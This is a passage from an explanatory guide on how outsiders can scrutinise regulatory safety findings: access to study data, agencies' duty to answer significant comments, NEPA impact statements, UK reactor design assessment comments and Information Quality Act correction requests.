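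No one appears to have published a count of the errors these consultations have caught or the conclusions they have changed. The nearest thing is the Commission's evaluation of EFSA's performance from 2017 to 2024. *EFSA's biological hazards work backed in survey* (Food Safety News, 2025) reported that the evaluation's public consultation drew 188 responses, including 59 from industry and 48 from public authorities, and that respondents rated EFSA's expertise highest on biological hazards and contaminants. In its report on 2025, EFSA (2026) gave a satisfaction rate of 68 percent from its own survey of more than 1,000 people. Neither result shows whether comments improved an assessment. Since the comments are public, a researcher could count the changes by comparing draft assessments with final ones.

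EFSA dealt with 610 scientific questions in 2025 and aims to cut the time each takes by 20 percent from 2023 levels by the end of 2027. That target could leave less time for comments. The European Commission's *Simplification Omnibus Package*, proposed in December 2025, would simplify ten food and feed laws, including the pesticide regulation, but not the General Food Law, which contains the duties on publication and consultation.

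### What each kind of access lets an outsider find

In the cement dispute, late access to the EPA's test details changed a judgment, and it mattered which details the EPA released. With the raw readings alone, the engineer Ralph Striker could have checked the EPA's average, but he needed the description of the sampling to conclude that the kiln had really exceeded the limit. If the EPA had released the readings and withheld the methods, as EFSA did with glyphosate, he would probably have missed the problem.

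A hypothetical mouse study shows what EFSA's partial release could have hidden. Suppose that 50 untreated mice develop no kidney tumours and 50 mice on a high dose develop three. If the chemical has no effect, all three tumours would fall in the treated group by chance about one time in eight, so the result is weak evidence of harm. A toxicologist would then want to know how common the tumour is in untreated mice from earlier experiments at the same laboratory. If the rate is 4 percent, a group of 50 untreated mice will have three or more cases about one time in three. If it is 0.4 percent, that will happen about one time in 900. The same results could therefore be reassuring or alarming depending on the background rate, which is the kind of figure the European parliamentarians had asked for.

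The undisclosed text might also mention that a pathologist re-examined the slides and found a tumour in one untreated mouse. The count would then be three against one, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that unfavourable to the chemical about three times in ten. Someone with only the final table could not ask why the count had changed.

| Access | Errors an outsider can find | Errors likely to stay hidden |
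|---|---|---|
| Summary | A conclusion that does not match the reported results; an obvious health effect that nobody tested | Wrong calculations, bad sampling, selective reporting |
| Redacted study with data but no methods | Wrong calculations, a poor choice of statistical test, an overlooked trend | Faults in design, dosing or diagnosis |
| Reading room, where visitors see documents on site and typically cannot copy them | Faults in design and clear contradictions | Anything that takes long calculations or a second specialist to find |
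| Access under agreement, with a copy to take away | Most errors in the documents and data supplied | Errors in files the company did not supply; others cannot easily check the reader's criticism |
| Independent reanalysis of the raw data | Wrong calculations and results that depend on one choice of method | Faulty measurements and unreported experiments |

The usefulness of a redacted study depends heavily on what the regulator removes. Readers can assess the science without a supplier's name, but removing the dosing schedule can make the results impossible to interpret. A reading room lets visitors see the whole file, but a cancer study may contain records for hundreds of animals, too many for anyone to reanalyse in an afternoon from handwritten notes. Where full publication is impossible, access under agreement seems the best compromise, provided that readers may publish their criticism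 and enough figures to support it. If a laboratory measured something badly but kept orderly records, none of these arrangements can reveal the error, and somebody has to repeat the experiment to find it.

### The case for secrecy

Companies argue that a competitor who obtains their studies gets free use of work that cost them millions. The trial judge in Monsanto's case called this a "free ride". A study can help its owner develop further products and win approval in other countries, and secrecy preserves that advantage. Bergeson, Roberts and Engler (2019), writing for companies that submit data under the Toxic Substances Control Act, argue that access to costly studies should reflect the intellectual property in them. Companies may also do less research if disclosure destroys the value of a study.

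The usual reply is that the law can let people read a study without letting competitors use it. Under the 1978 version of FIFRA, the EPA had to wait ten years before using data on a new active ingredient to support a rival's application, unless the data's owner agreed. For most other data, a rival had to offer the owner compensation during the first 15 years, and an arbitrator could set the amount. The Supreme Court noted that Monsanto had continued to expand its research and submit data after the disclosure rules changed. That is some evidence against the fear that companies will do less research, but it covers only a few years at one unusually successful company.

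These protections work less well abroad. O'Connor observed that publishing a study might affect its owner's position in foreign markets, while the EPA's internal use of it does not. A competitor could submit a published copy to a foreign regulator that does not ask who paid for the work. This is the best argument for the American bar on giving data to multinational companies. But the bar also limits what independent scientists can share. Regulators could protect owners without that limit by refusing to accept a study from anyone who lacks the owner's permission.

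The trial judge in *Monsanto* thought disclosure had little benefit to weigh against these losses, because the public could already learn from the EPA's approval and the product label that a pesticide was safe. The Supreme Court left Congress to decide how much the public should see, and added that disclosure can act as a check on the EPA and help people judge the risks of using a product. The trial judge's argument also assumes that the EPA's finding is correct, which commenters want to test.

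Secrecy is easier to justify for formulas and manufacturing processes than for toxicity results. A rival can copy a process without the regulator knowing, but to profit from a toxicity study, it usually has to submit the study to a regulator, which can reject the submission or require the rival to pay.

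## Writing comments that an agency must answer

A commenter who has the data, or as much of it as the law allows, still has to use it to make a significant comment. The agency can leave any other comment unanswered and still defend its rule in court.

### Where the duty comes from

Courts developed the duty to respond in the 1960s and 1970s, when agencies began making major policy through rules. As Levin explains, judges treated it as part of arbitrary-and-capricious review, because an agency that ignores the main criticisms of its rule has not reasoned properly. In 1968 the D.C. Circuit wrote that an agency's published explanation should let judges see which major issues came up and why the agency reacted to them as it did. The Second Circuit applied similar reasoning in the smoked-fish case.

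In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court for the first time described agencies' duty to answer comments as a procedural requirement of the Administrative Procedure Act. The statement was dictum, a remark that the decision did not depend on, but lower courts have followed it without hesitation, and four conservative justices later relied on it in a dissent. The change matters most for rules that nobody is likely to challenge in court, because agencies have to answer comments on those too.

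An agency owes the duty to answer comments to the public at large, and individual commenters have few rights under it. The agency can answer 50 people in one paragraph without naming any of them. Someone who gets no reply probably cannot sue over that alone, because the Supreme Court held in *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009) that losing a procedural right is not enough without some concrete harm. A toxicologist whose comment the EPA ignored would therefore need a plaintiff whom the rule affects, such as someone living beside a factory it covers.

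People who comment on an interim final rule, which is already in force, are in a weaker position. In 2020 the Supreme Court considered a rule that exempted religious organisations from providing contraception coverage. An appeals court had rejected the final version because the agencies changed nothing after reading the comments and mostly repeated their original arguments. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that the Act does not require an agency to show an open mind. Levin accepts the result but thinks the justices should have stressed that the agencies did reply to the comments. A reply at least forces officials to address an argument they would rather not reopen.

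### Which comments are significant

A significant comment must make a point that would change the rule, and it must also be relevant. In 1992, the Ninth Circuit rejected a mining association's complaint that the EPA had not answered comments about how few inactive mines there were. The court said the number did not matter, because the rule depended on whether water from those mines was likely to be contaminated, and none of the comments disputed that it was.

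Agencies also need not answer comments that are obscure, purely speculative, or buried in a long advocacy document. But they can no longer simply state that they considered every comment. In 2003 the D.C. Circuit struck down a farm credit rule because the agency had noted that a letter cited certain laws but had not analysed the letter's argument.

Courts can disagree about whether an agency had to answer a comment. US tax law gives landowners a deduction if they permanently give up the right to develop their land in order to conserve it. A Treasury regulation covered what happens to the money if conservation later becomes impossible and the land is sold. A land conservancy warned that this provision might put donors off. The Eleventh Circuit decided in 2021 that the Treasury had answered too briefly. The Sixth Circuit decided in 2022 that the Treasury had not needed to answer, because the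 conservancy had voiced a general worry and "left Treasury to guess" how that worry related to the provision. A worked example of a donor who would lose money might have persuaded both courts that the comment needed an answer.

The law professor Daniel Deacon has suggested asking whether a comment might have changed the agency's mind. Levin thinks almost any comment could pass that test and would instead ask whether the agency could reasonably have failed to consider it. Levin's test is also useful to someone revising a draft comment, who can imagine an official with several hundred comments and a deadline and ask whether skipping this one would look unreasonable.

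Under a rule called issue exhaustion, challengers can raise in court only the objections that someone already put to the agency. They can rely on a stranger's comment, and Levin argues that even a challenger who never commented should be able to, though few courts have considered that question. The rule has an exception for points so central that the agency should have examined them without prompting. Depending on the exception is risky, because the D.C. Circuit applied it to an agency's "key assumptions" in 2014 but enforced the ordinary rule against challengers in another case in 2018. A small group with little time might do best to read the docket shortly before the deadline and write about whatever other commenters have missed.

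### Rewriting a weak comment

Suppose an agency proposes to limit a solvent in workplace air to an average of 10 parts per million (ppm) over an eight-hour shift. Its risk assessment starts from a study in which rats that breathed 300 ppm had no liver damage. The agency divides 300 by 30, to allow for differences between rats and people and among people themselves, and concludes that 10 ppm is safe. A factory worker writes:

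> I have worked with this solvent for 19 years and I am very worried about the proposed limit. Many studies show that it damages the liver. Ten parts per million is far too high. Please put workers' health ahead of profits.

All of this may be true, but it gives the agency nothing to check. The worker does not name a study or say where the agency went wrong.

The worker can first improve the comment by naming the finding it disputes, which is the conclusion in chapter 4 of the risk assessment that exposure to 10 ppm for eight hours a day will not damage the liver. The comment can then reach the scientist who wrote the chapter, and nobody can mistake it for a general complaint about policy.

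The comment then identifies the agency's error. The methods section of the rat study shows that the animals breathed the solvent for six hours a day, but the agency applied the result to an eight-hour shift without adjusting for the extra two hours.

The worker then needs evidence that the two hours matter. The agency could reply that liver damage depends on the highest concentration a person breathes, however long the exposure lasts. A second study would help if it found that damage increased with hours of exposure at the same concentration. The agency also has to accept the study. In *How can academic researchers more effectively contribute to environmental toxicology and health*, Meyer, Boxer and colleagues (2026) report that systematic reviews used by policymakers often keep only about 5 percent of the papers they find. The rest fail criteria that academics often don't know about. A commenter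 should look up the agency's criteria and explain how the study meets them.

Meyer and colleagues also note that agencies often describe the uncertainties in their own assessments. Those passages are a good place to start looking for an error. Meyer and colleagues' sources include a 2024 survey of former EPA regulators by Topazian, McGinty and Hearne.

The fourth step is to show how much correcting the error changes the proposed limit. If damage depends on concentration multiplied by time, 300 ppm for six hours is equivalent to 225 ppm for eight. Dividing 225 by the agency's own factor of 30 gives 7.5 ppm, a quarter below the proposed limit of 10 ppm. This step is the most likely to make the comment significant, because the agency could not accept the correction without changing the limit. The agency could probably ignore an error if correcting it only moved the limit from 10 to 9.98 ppm.

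Finally, the worker should propose an alternative. Deacon argues that the case for making agencies explain themselves is especially clear when they reject an option that a commenter actually put forward. Here the options are a limit of 7.5 ppm, or a limit of 10 ppm with no more than six hours' exposure a day, which gives the same total dose. The comment now reads:

> Chapter 4 of the risk assessment concludes that workers can breathe 10 ppm for eight hours a day without liver damage. It bases this on a study in which rats breathed 300 ppm for six hours a day (methods section attached). The assessment makes no adjustment for the longer working day. A second study, also attached, found that liver damage increased with hours of exposure at a constant concentration. Adjusting 300 ppm from six hours to eight gives 225 ppm, and dividing by the agency's factor of 30 gives 7.5 ppm. I ask the agency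 to adopt 7.5 ppm, or to allow no more than six hours a day at 10 ppm. If it does neither, please explain why the length of exposure makes no difference. I have worked with this solvent for 19 years and am normally exposed for the full eight hours.

The comment still includes the worker's experience, which now supports the argument by showing that people breathe the solvent all day. The agency may refuse anyway, perhaps because it thinks the second study is poor, but it would have to give that reason in writing, and a court could examine it.

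The comment is also short enough that nobody could claim its objection was buried. A longer submission should put the main objection on the first page and the supporting material in attachments. The pocket guide from CSLDF (2022), a legal defence fund for climate scientists, includes advice for scientists with federal or state funding on how to take part safely.

### The unanswered objection in *Ohio v. EPA*

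In 2024 the Supreme Court halted a national air pollution plan because the EPA had not properly answered an objection from industry commenters, who said the plan might no longer be cost-effective if it covered fewer states. The Clean Air Act requires states to control pollution that drifts into downwind states, and the EPA must impose its own plan on any state whose plan is inadequate. The EPA proposed a plan for 23 states, but legal disputes then removed about half of them.

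Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, found no reasoned response from the EPA to this objection. The Court therefore thought the challengers were likely to win and suspended the plan while the case continued. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, argued that the comments had not made the point with "reasonable specificity". By her account, only one comment in a huge file had raised it, and only ambiguously. She also thought the alleged mistake had probably not affected the EPA's decision.

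Critics of the ruling complain that courts can now block a rule the country needs over a fairly minor gap in an agency's explanation. Levin does not think the case shows that the duty to answer comments should be abolished, but he sees such harms as a reason for judges to be careful about how aggressively they enforce it.

The objection in *Ohio* is a poor model for commenters because it would have failed if one more justice had voted against it. Commenters could have addressed both of Barrett's complaints by recalculating the plan's costs and benefits with several states removed. Similarly, if another safety finding depends on an assumption that may not last, commenters can show how the result changes without it.

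### When the decision does not depend on the science

The dispute over greenhouse gases shows how a detailed scientific comment can fail to address the grounds on which an agency finally acts. The Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) that greenhouse gases are pollutants under the Clean Air Act. Two years later the EPA found that they threaten public health and welfare, and this endangerment finding became the basis for American climate regulation.

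In 2025 the EPA proposed to rescind its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health and welfare, along with greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. A Department of Energy working group had written a report on climate change that was also open to comment. Economists and other scholars at a Washington research institute identified errors in the report's treatment of the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the harm from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. Resources for the Future's *Evidence and Policy* describes their comments as part of a wider effort to correct the government's regulatory analysis. EDGI's *Public Comments* includes an objection that researchers who track changes in federal environmental information filed with the EPA on 22 September 2025.

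The EPA went ahead and rescinded its 2009 endangerment finding. According to *Overturning the Endangerment Finding Threatens Americans’ Health, Wealth, and Security*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the legal case for the rescission does not challenge the science behind the finding, despite the rhetoric surrounding the decision.

A scientific comment is much harder to use in court when the agency bases its decision on a legal argument. If an agency argues that a law gives it no power to regulate a gas, it could accept every correction to a climate report and still reach the same decision. The corrections may matter outside the proceeding, for instance if another agency later cites the report.

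Commenters can protect themselves by addressing each of an agency's reasons separately. To answer a legal reason, they need to explain why the agency has misread the statute, then show how the scientific evidence fits its wording. This will probably not persuade the agency. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen* found that agencies respond least favourably to comments attacking the legal basis of prominent rules. The main value of such a comment is to keep the argument available for a court.

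### What a court can order

If an agency fails to answer a significant comment, a court can strike the rule down or send it back for a better explanation. It can also suspend a rule before reaching a final decision, as in *Ohio*. None of these orders settles whether the chemical or emission level is safe. The agency may be able to write the missing answer and issue the same rule again.

Nearly 40 percent of the rules that courts struck down failed because the agency had not adequately explained or documented its reasoning, according to an estimate cited in *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings* (2012), by the law professor Wagner. But most rules never reach a court judgment. Wagner studied all 90 of the EPA's emission standards for toxic air pollutants and found that courts had reviewed only 8 percent of them to judgment, or about seven rules.

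Wagner doubts that the low rate of litigation means most of the rules were good, because there were signs that many had problems from the public's point of view. Industry and EPA officials had worked out most of the rules with no input from anyone else, so often nobody was ready to sue on the public's behalf.

Public interest groups won nearly all the cases they did bring, but their victories had little effect. For most of the rules that courts struck down, the EPA ignored the ruling or read it narrowly, and had not issued a replacement by the time of the study. These results come from one programme at one agency and are well over a decade old, but they suggest that a win in court may not be enough to change what an agency does.

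Wagner also suggests that the threat of a lawsuit can make participation more unequal. If officials give their most careful answers to people who might sue, a company with lawyers has an advantage even if it never sues. An outsider with a strong technical point can reduce that advantage by finding an organisation that could bring a case and getting it to make the same point, or at least to cite the outsider's comment.

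### Whether the duty slows agencies down

Many administrative lawyers worry about ossification, in which procedural demands make rules so slow and expensive to write that agencies avoid writing them. The duty to respond adds to the work because staff have to find every point that a judge might later consider significant, and a well-funded group can submit many such points. Judges who know little about air pollution or toxicology may then give a small omission more weight than it deserves.

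Levin accepts that this sometimes happens, but compares the duty to respond with the Regulatory Accountability Act, a bill that the House of Representatives passed in 2011 but that never became law. The bill would have required agencies to discuss a fixed list of considerations for every rule, and a court could have overturned a rule for treating any of them too thinly. Agencies would have had to write about issues that nobody involved cared about, whereas under the duty to respond the commenters choose the issues. A section of the American Bar Association made this argument to Congress in a letter that Levin helped prepare, which described rulemaking as "to a large extent self-regulating".

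That is a good argument against a checklist, but it is less convincing against people who want fewer procedures of any kind. It also assumes that somebody will raise the important points. In Wagner's study, most of the air toxics rules drew no comments from anyone outside industry, so an error that favoured industry could easily have gone unmentioned. The better defence of the duty may be that the work it requires depends on the quality of the comments, since an agency has few replies to write when a rule attracts no serious objections.

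The Administrative Conference of the United States has tried to help agencies write explanations that will survive in court. It commissioned a report from Deacon, partly about the Supreme Court's decision to end *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Forthcoming ACUS Paper Explores Whether Agency Experts Are “Unbothered” By Loper Bright* (2026) previewed the report in March. In June 2026 the Conference's members adopted a recommendation on preambles (Administrative Conference of the United States, *Adoption of Recommendations*).

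The proposed advice, as summarised in the Federal Register notice for the June meeting, is that agencies should explain in the preambles to both proposed and final rules how they determined their legal authority, evaluated the evidence, and reached their policy decisions. The advice is not binding, and following it could mean more writing at the start. These explanations would help commenters most in the preamble to a proposed rule, because they could see before the deadline whether the agency's decision depends on its science or on its reading of the law.

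## Commenting on environmental impact statements and licence applications

Agencies make many safety findings about individual projects, such as mines, railways or reactors, without writing a rule. In the United States, outsiders often comment on these findings through a project's environmental impact statement. The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires federal agencies to prepare one before they build, fund or approve a project that would significantly affect the environment. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)*, the agency must take a "hard look" at the effects and consider alternatives.

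An agency may still approve a harmful project after receiving public comments. *Public Comment Periods and Federal Environmental Impact Statements*, an academic review, notes that an agency can lawfully decide against that input. Commenters can only try to show that the agency has misjudged the risks or missed a safer option.

### From scoping to supplement

An impact statement begins with scoping, in which the agency announces the project and decides what to study. Commenters should look closely at the project's stated purpose, because it limits the alternatives the agency will consider. The US Army Corps of Engineers' *Pebble Project Appendix B* (2020), part of the impact statement for a proposed mine, defined the purpose as developing and operating a copper, gold and molybdenum mine in Alaska to meet demand. The Corps dropped every option that did not fit this purpose before considering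 whether it was practical. Anyone who wanted the Corps to compare the mine with recycling more copper had to challenge the purpose first.

Scoping is also the time to tell the agency about evidence it should use. In August 2025 the Forest Service announced an environmental impact statement on repealing a 2001 rule that restricts road building in national forests, citing wildfire as one reason. Three weeks later ELPC (2025), an environmental law group, replied that the new statement must address the extensive analysis behind the original rule. According to that analysis, the restrictions could save the agency money.

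The draft statement gives outsiders their first opportunity to check the agency's work, including its accident scenarios. Suppose the draft for a mine covers a small leak from the waste dam but leaves out a collapse because engineers put the chance at 1 in 10,000 a year. Over 20 years of mining, that is a 0.2 percent chance. But the waste stays behind the dam after the mine closes, and over 500 years the chance is about 5 percent. A commenter who submits this calculation gives the agency a specific reason to study a collapse.

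Baseline data describe the place as it would be without the project, and every estimate of harm starts from them. If surveyors counted a river's salmon only in a bad year, the draft statement will understate how many the project could kill. Cumulative effects are the project's effects combined with those of other activities. A mine's discharge might be harmless alone but push a river over a safe limit if two other mines already discharge into it. A commenter can list the other sources and add up the total.

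The final statement contains the revised analysis, normally with responses to comments. Jeff Ruch of Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility, an advocacy group, points out that agencies respond to issues, so one letter that raises five issues should get five answers. If the project or the evidence later changes significantly, the agency may have to write a supplement, which can give outsiders another chance to comment. In comments on a draft supplement for the Ambler Road, a proposed industrial road to an Alaskan mining district, Wilderness Watch (2023) and other groups objected that key baseline information was still missing and asked the government to withdraw approvals it had already given.

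### What the law still requires

For decades, most of the detail about these stages came from the regulations of the Council on Environmental Quality, a White House body. The Council's withdrawal of those regulations took effect in April 2025, and its *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the withdrawal final on 8 January. The law firm Pillsbury notes that no comment changed the Council's conclusion that it lacks authority to bind other agencies.

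NEPA itself still requires an agency to prepare a statement for a project with significant effects and to consult other federal agencies that have relevant expertise. Since Congress amended the Act in 2023, agencies have also had to ask the public for comments on alternatives, impacts and relevant studies in the notice that starts the process. But the Act does not require agencies to publish a draft for public comment, so it guarantees the public a say only at the start, before there is any analysis to criticise.

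Whether the public sees a draft therefore depends largely on the agency. The departments of Energy, the Interior and Agriculture no longer have to offer drafts for comment, according to *Rolling back NEPA puts clean energy progress and public trust at risk* (2025), by the environmental advocacy group CATF. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Administration Issues New Revised Permitting Rules* reported that the Department of Agriculture, which includes the Forest Service, would stop publishing drafts.

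The US Navy still takes comments on draft environmental impact statements. Its *EIS Fact Sheet* gives a comment period of 14 April to 12 June 2026 for one project in the western Pacific. For another project that spring, the Navy allowed 60 days instead of the typical 45.

The new arrangements are also easier to change because agencies have moved most of their procedures into guidance documents, which they can usually rewrite without notice and comment, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Federal Agencies Overhaul Longstanding NEPA Regulations*. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which approves interstate gas pipelines, is an exception. The Environmental Law Institute's *NEPA Roundup* reports that the Commission kept its own regulations and planned only to remove references to the Council's.

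Where a draft is optional, scoping may be the only chance to comment, so commenters should use it fully and ask in writing for a draft. They should also supply missing data if they can. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker* reports that the new procedures bar agencies from doing new research to complete a review, so pointing out a gap may not get it filled. An agency may reuse an old statement for a new project, and Earthjustice complained to the Department of the Interior that nothing guarantees a comment period when that happens.

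### The *Seven County* decision

In 2025 the Supreme Court made it harder to challenge an impact statement for what it leaves out. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of the Uinta Basin in Utah. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, had prepared a statement of more than 3,600 pages, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). Environmental groups and a Colorado county argued that the Board should have studied the effects of the extra drilling and refining the railway would encourage, and the D.C. Circuit agreed.

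The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by eight votes to none on 29 May 2025. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025), the Court held that the lower court had failed to give the Board substantial deference and had wrongly required it to consider projects separate in time and place from the railway. The Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews* reports that the Council on Environmental Quality repeated the point about separate projects in non-binding advice to agencies that September.

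Commenters now need to separate a project's own effects from those of other projects it makes possible. An oil spill from the railway would count as its own effect, even if a river carried the oil a long way, but pollution from a new oil well probably would not. Existing pollution may still be relevant as part of the baseline, since a river that already contains mercury can safely take less of it from a new mine.

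Even a commenter who proves a serious omission may not stop the project. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* notes that a court can send a faulty statement back for more analysis without cancelling the approval in the meantime.

### How often comments change impact statements

The best available figures suggest that public comments have often changed environmental impact statements. *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) examined 108 statements spanning 22 years and found that comments led to substantive changes in 62 percent of cases. Agencies changed the alternatives in 78 statements and credited comments in 69 of those. They changed their plans for reducing harm in 45 statements and chose a new preferred alternative in 21 of 104, crediting comments every time.

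These results depend on the agencies' own explanations, and an agency has a reason to credit the public because doing so makes it look responsive. If it credits comments every time it changes a plan for reducing harm, it is probably leaving out other influences, such as its own engineers or the company behind the project. The figures also do not show whether the changes made anyone safer. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the complaint that commenting on impact statements is an empty ritual. If agencies stop publishing drafts, researchers will find it harder to repeat the study because they will have no earlier version to compare with the final one.

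### How Britain takes comments on reactor designs

In Britain, a company that wants approval for a reactor design answers public comments itself, while the regulators monitor the responses. This happens during Generic Design Assessment, a voluntary review held before anyone has permission to build the reactor at a particular site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation examines safety and security, and the Environment Agency examines waste and pollution.

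The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment (GDA) Comments Process* (2023) sets out the current rules. The company must publish its safety, security and environmental submissions on its website, except for commercially confidential or security-sensitive material. It takes comments from the second of the review's three steps until about four months before the review ends. It aims to reply to each comment within 30 days, and sends the regulators both the comment and the reply. If the company thinks a comment is irrelevant, the regulators decide whether it must answer.

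The rules do not encourage debate. Someone who finds a reply unconvincing has to submit a new comment. The regulators read the exchanges and use them in their own assessments where relevant.

### Five years and 73 comments

The assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design proposed for Bradwell in Essex, began in January 2017. It ended on 7 February 2022, when both regulators approved the design (General Nuclear System, *Final Submissions*, 2022). General Nuclear System was the company representing the reactor's Chinese and French backers.

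The company took comments for nearly four years and received 73, according to the Environment Agency's *Assessing new nuclear power station designs* (2022). Earlier reactor assessments drew a similar response, according to Bradwell B's *Comments process on UK HPR1000 nuclear technology ends*. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Summary of the Step 4 Assessment of the UK HPR1000 Reactor* (2022) reports that the regulators sent the company 1,774 queries and 60 formal observations about possible shortfalls. The company made 95 changes to the design during the assessment, but the published total does not show how many, if any, began with a public comment.

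General Nuclear System's *Common comment themes* lists what people asked about. Some questions were technical, such as how the reactor building would filter radioactive air and how the design allowed for rising seas. Others were about spent fuel, cyber security, childhood cancer and the involvement of a Chinese company. People also objected to nuclear power in general or to the Bradwell site, neither of which the assessment covered.

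The Environment Agency also consulted the public on its own preliminary conclusions for 12 weeks in early 2021. It received 52 responses, including two blank ones and one duplicate, and published a reply to the points they raised. In its replies on management systems, waste, discharges and monitoring, the agency did not report changing any finding because of a comment. Some comments raised problems it had already found. For example, one respondent asked why the estimated discharges were no lower than those of earlier designs, which the agency had already asked the company.

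One comment prompted the agency to make an extra check. The respondent cited United Nations data as evidence that reactors of this type release particles that emit alpha radiation, which is especially harmful inside the body. The agency went back to the calculated contents of the reactor's cooling water and found that alpha activity was about a millionth of the activity from corroded metal. It kept its view that any release would be too small to detect.

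The agency's overall position did change after the consultation. It had proposed an interim approval with six potential issues outstanding, but eventually gave full approval because the company had resolved the issues to the agency's satisfaction.

A comment may have led an inspector to ask a useful question without anyone recording the connection. But outsiders had little chance of finding something the regulators had missed. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had more than 40 specialist inspectors on the final step and spent about £9.3 million on outside experts over the whole assessment. Six respondents to the Environment Agency said the documents were very technical. A qualified auditor of management systems complained that the agency had not shown enough of its evidence for an outsider to judge its conclusions. The agency replied that it had inspected the company's systems and was satisfied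 with them.

### Arguing with an applicant

Someone who comments on a proposed rule is trying to persuade the agency that wrote it, whereas a commenter in a reactor assessment is disputing a company's argument while the regulator is still deciding whether to accept it. The company has to show that its design is acceptably safe, so a commenter can usefully point out a gap in the argument without proposing a better design or a different limit.

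The regulators examine the claims in a company's safety case, then the arguments for them, and then the evidence. One commenter asked why the UK HPR1000 had no core catcher, a structure that holds molten fuel if it escapes from the reactor vessel. The company replied that the design doesn't need one because it floods the space around the vessel with water. Its claim is that molten fuel will stay in the vessel, and its argument is that the water will remove heat fast enough. To test the evidence, a commenter could ask how soon the water must arrive, what happens if a valve sticks, and which experiments show that the steel vessel would survive. A general description of the system would not answer those questions.

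A poor reply to a comment has fewer consequences than in American rulemaking, where a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. The company's obligation to reply comes from procedures it agrees with the regulators, and the Environment Agency's approval is formally only advice. The commenter mostly depends on an inspector noticing the weak reply and following it up.

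The documents also change during the assessment. General Nuclear System issued the final versions of its main safety and environmental reports in October 2021, after comments had closed on 17 September, so the public could not use the comments process to challenge the versions the regulators based their decisions on. In the American dispute over airline fees, the whole rule was overturned because of evidence that arrived after the comment period.

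The regulators gave their approval but left 243 findings on safety and security and 45 on the environment for a future operator to resolve. Outsiders can use these published lists when someone applies to build the reactor at a particular site. The Environment Agency takes comments on applications for operating permits and again on its proposed decisions.

Companies can now stop after the second step, as Holtec did with its small SMR-300 reactor, according to the Environment Agency's *Holtec’s SMR-300 completes Generic Design Assessment*. They still have to take comments on their own websites, but the Environment Agency holds its public consultation only in the third step. The agency plans to open one on the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor in February 2027, according to its *Regulating modular nuclear reactors* (2026). British regulators are reviewing the process so that they can rely more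 on foreign regulators' assessments, though the Office for Nuclear Regulation says this will not affect ongoing projects.

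## Requesting correction and peer review of agency science

Agencies publish many safety findings outside any rulemaking or permit. A cancer estimate for a chemical may appear years before an agency uses it in a rule, and until then there is no proposal to comment on. The Information Quality Act, a short provision in a 2000 spending law, gives outsiders a way to challenge such publications. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and regulations, to write guidelines on the quality of government information. It also required agencies to let "affected persons" seek corrections.

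### What the standards cover

OMB's guidelines apply to information that an agency disseminates, meaning that the agency starts or sponsors its distribution to the public. The Congressional Research Service (2004) notes that information includes facts or data "in any medium or form". The guidelines exclude press releases, archived records, court-like proceedings and replies to Freedom of Information Act requests. They cover an outside study only if the agency uses it in a way that suggests the agency agrees with it. An outsider can therefore challenge a company's toxicity study if the agency uses it to support a risk assessment, but not if the study is only filed in a docket.

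Information must have utility, integrity and objectivity. Utility means that it is useful to its intended readers, and integrity means that it is secure. Most scientific disputes are about objectivity, which requires that the information be accurate, reliable and unbiased, and that the agency present it that way.

Influential information has to meet a stricter test. *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act*, by OMB's acting director (Vought, 2019), explains that information is influential if an agency would find it difficult to reach the same decision without it. The agency must describe its data and methods well enough for a qualified outsider to reproduce the analysis. This doesn't guarantee that the analysis is right, since repeating a flawed method gives the same wrong answer. OMB decided not to require agencies to have their results confirmed, because it thought that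 standard was too strict.

### Filing a request for correction

Before filing, a requester should check whether the agency is already taking comments on the same information, because the agency may treat the request as one more comment. The requester should also look for earlier replies to the same argument. OMB's *Improving Implementation of the Information Quality Act* (2023), a set of answers to agencies' questions, allows agencies to answer a repeated argument with a brief letter pointing to the previous response.

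A good request identifies the publication and passage, explains the error with evidence, names the standard the error violates and proposes a correction. It also describes how the information affects the requester. This is usually easy to show, since the Department of Education counts anyone who may use, benefit from or be harmed by the information as affected. A request can address problems such as factual errors, faulty data and misused statistical techniques, but objections to the agency's policy do not belong in it.

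The office that published the information usually drafts the reply. Under Vought's memo, agencies have at most 120 days to respond, unless the requester agrees to wait longer. They must answer each argument about data quality and show OMB the draft. They don't have to redo an assessment whenever a new study appears, and can consider the study at the next scheduled revision.

A dissatisfied requester can appeal by filing a request for reconsideration. The EPA asks for appeals within 90 days, while the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, allows 30 working days. The people who decide the appeal must not have worked on the first reply, and they should be senior enough to overrule colleagues. The original experts may still advise them.

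Peer review is often the requester's biggest obstacle. If independent outside experts have formally reviewed the information, the agency can presume it is objective and cite their reviews.

### Commenting during peer review

OMB's peer review bulletin of December 2004 requires agencies to have specialists review influential scientific information before publication. It sets stricter rules for highly influential assessments, such as those that could have an economic impact of more than $500 million in a year or that are novel, controversial or likely to set a precedent. The bulletin exempts urgent health and safety information and most permit decisions.

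Agencies must choose reviewers with relevant expertise and a balance of scientific viewpoints, and check them for conflicts of interest. Nobody who helped write the draft may review it. For highly influential assessments, agencies must generally find reviewers outside their own staff and should avoid using the same people repeatedly.

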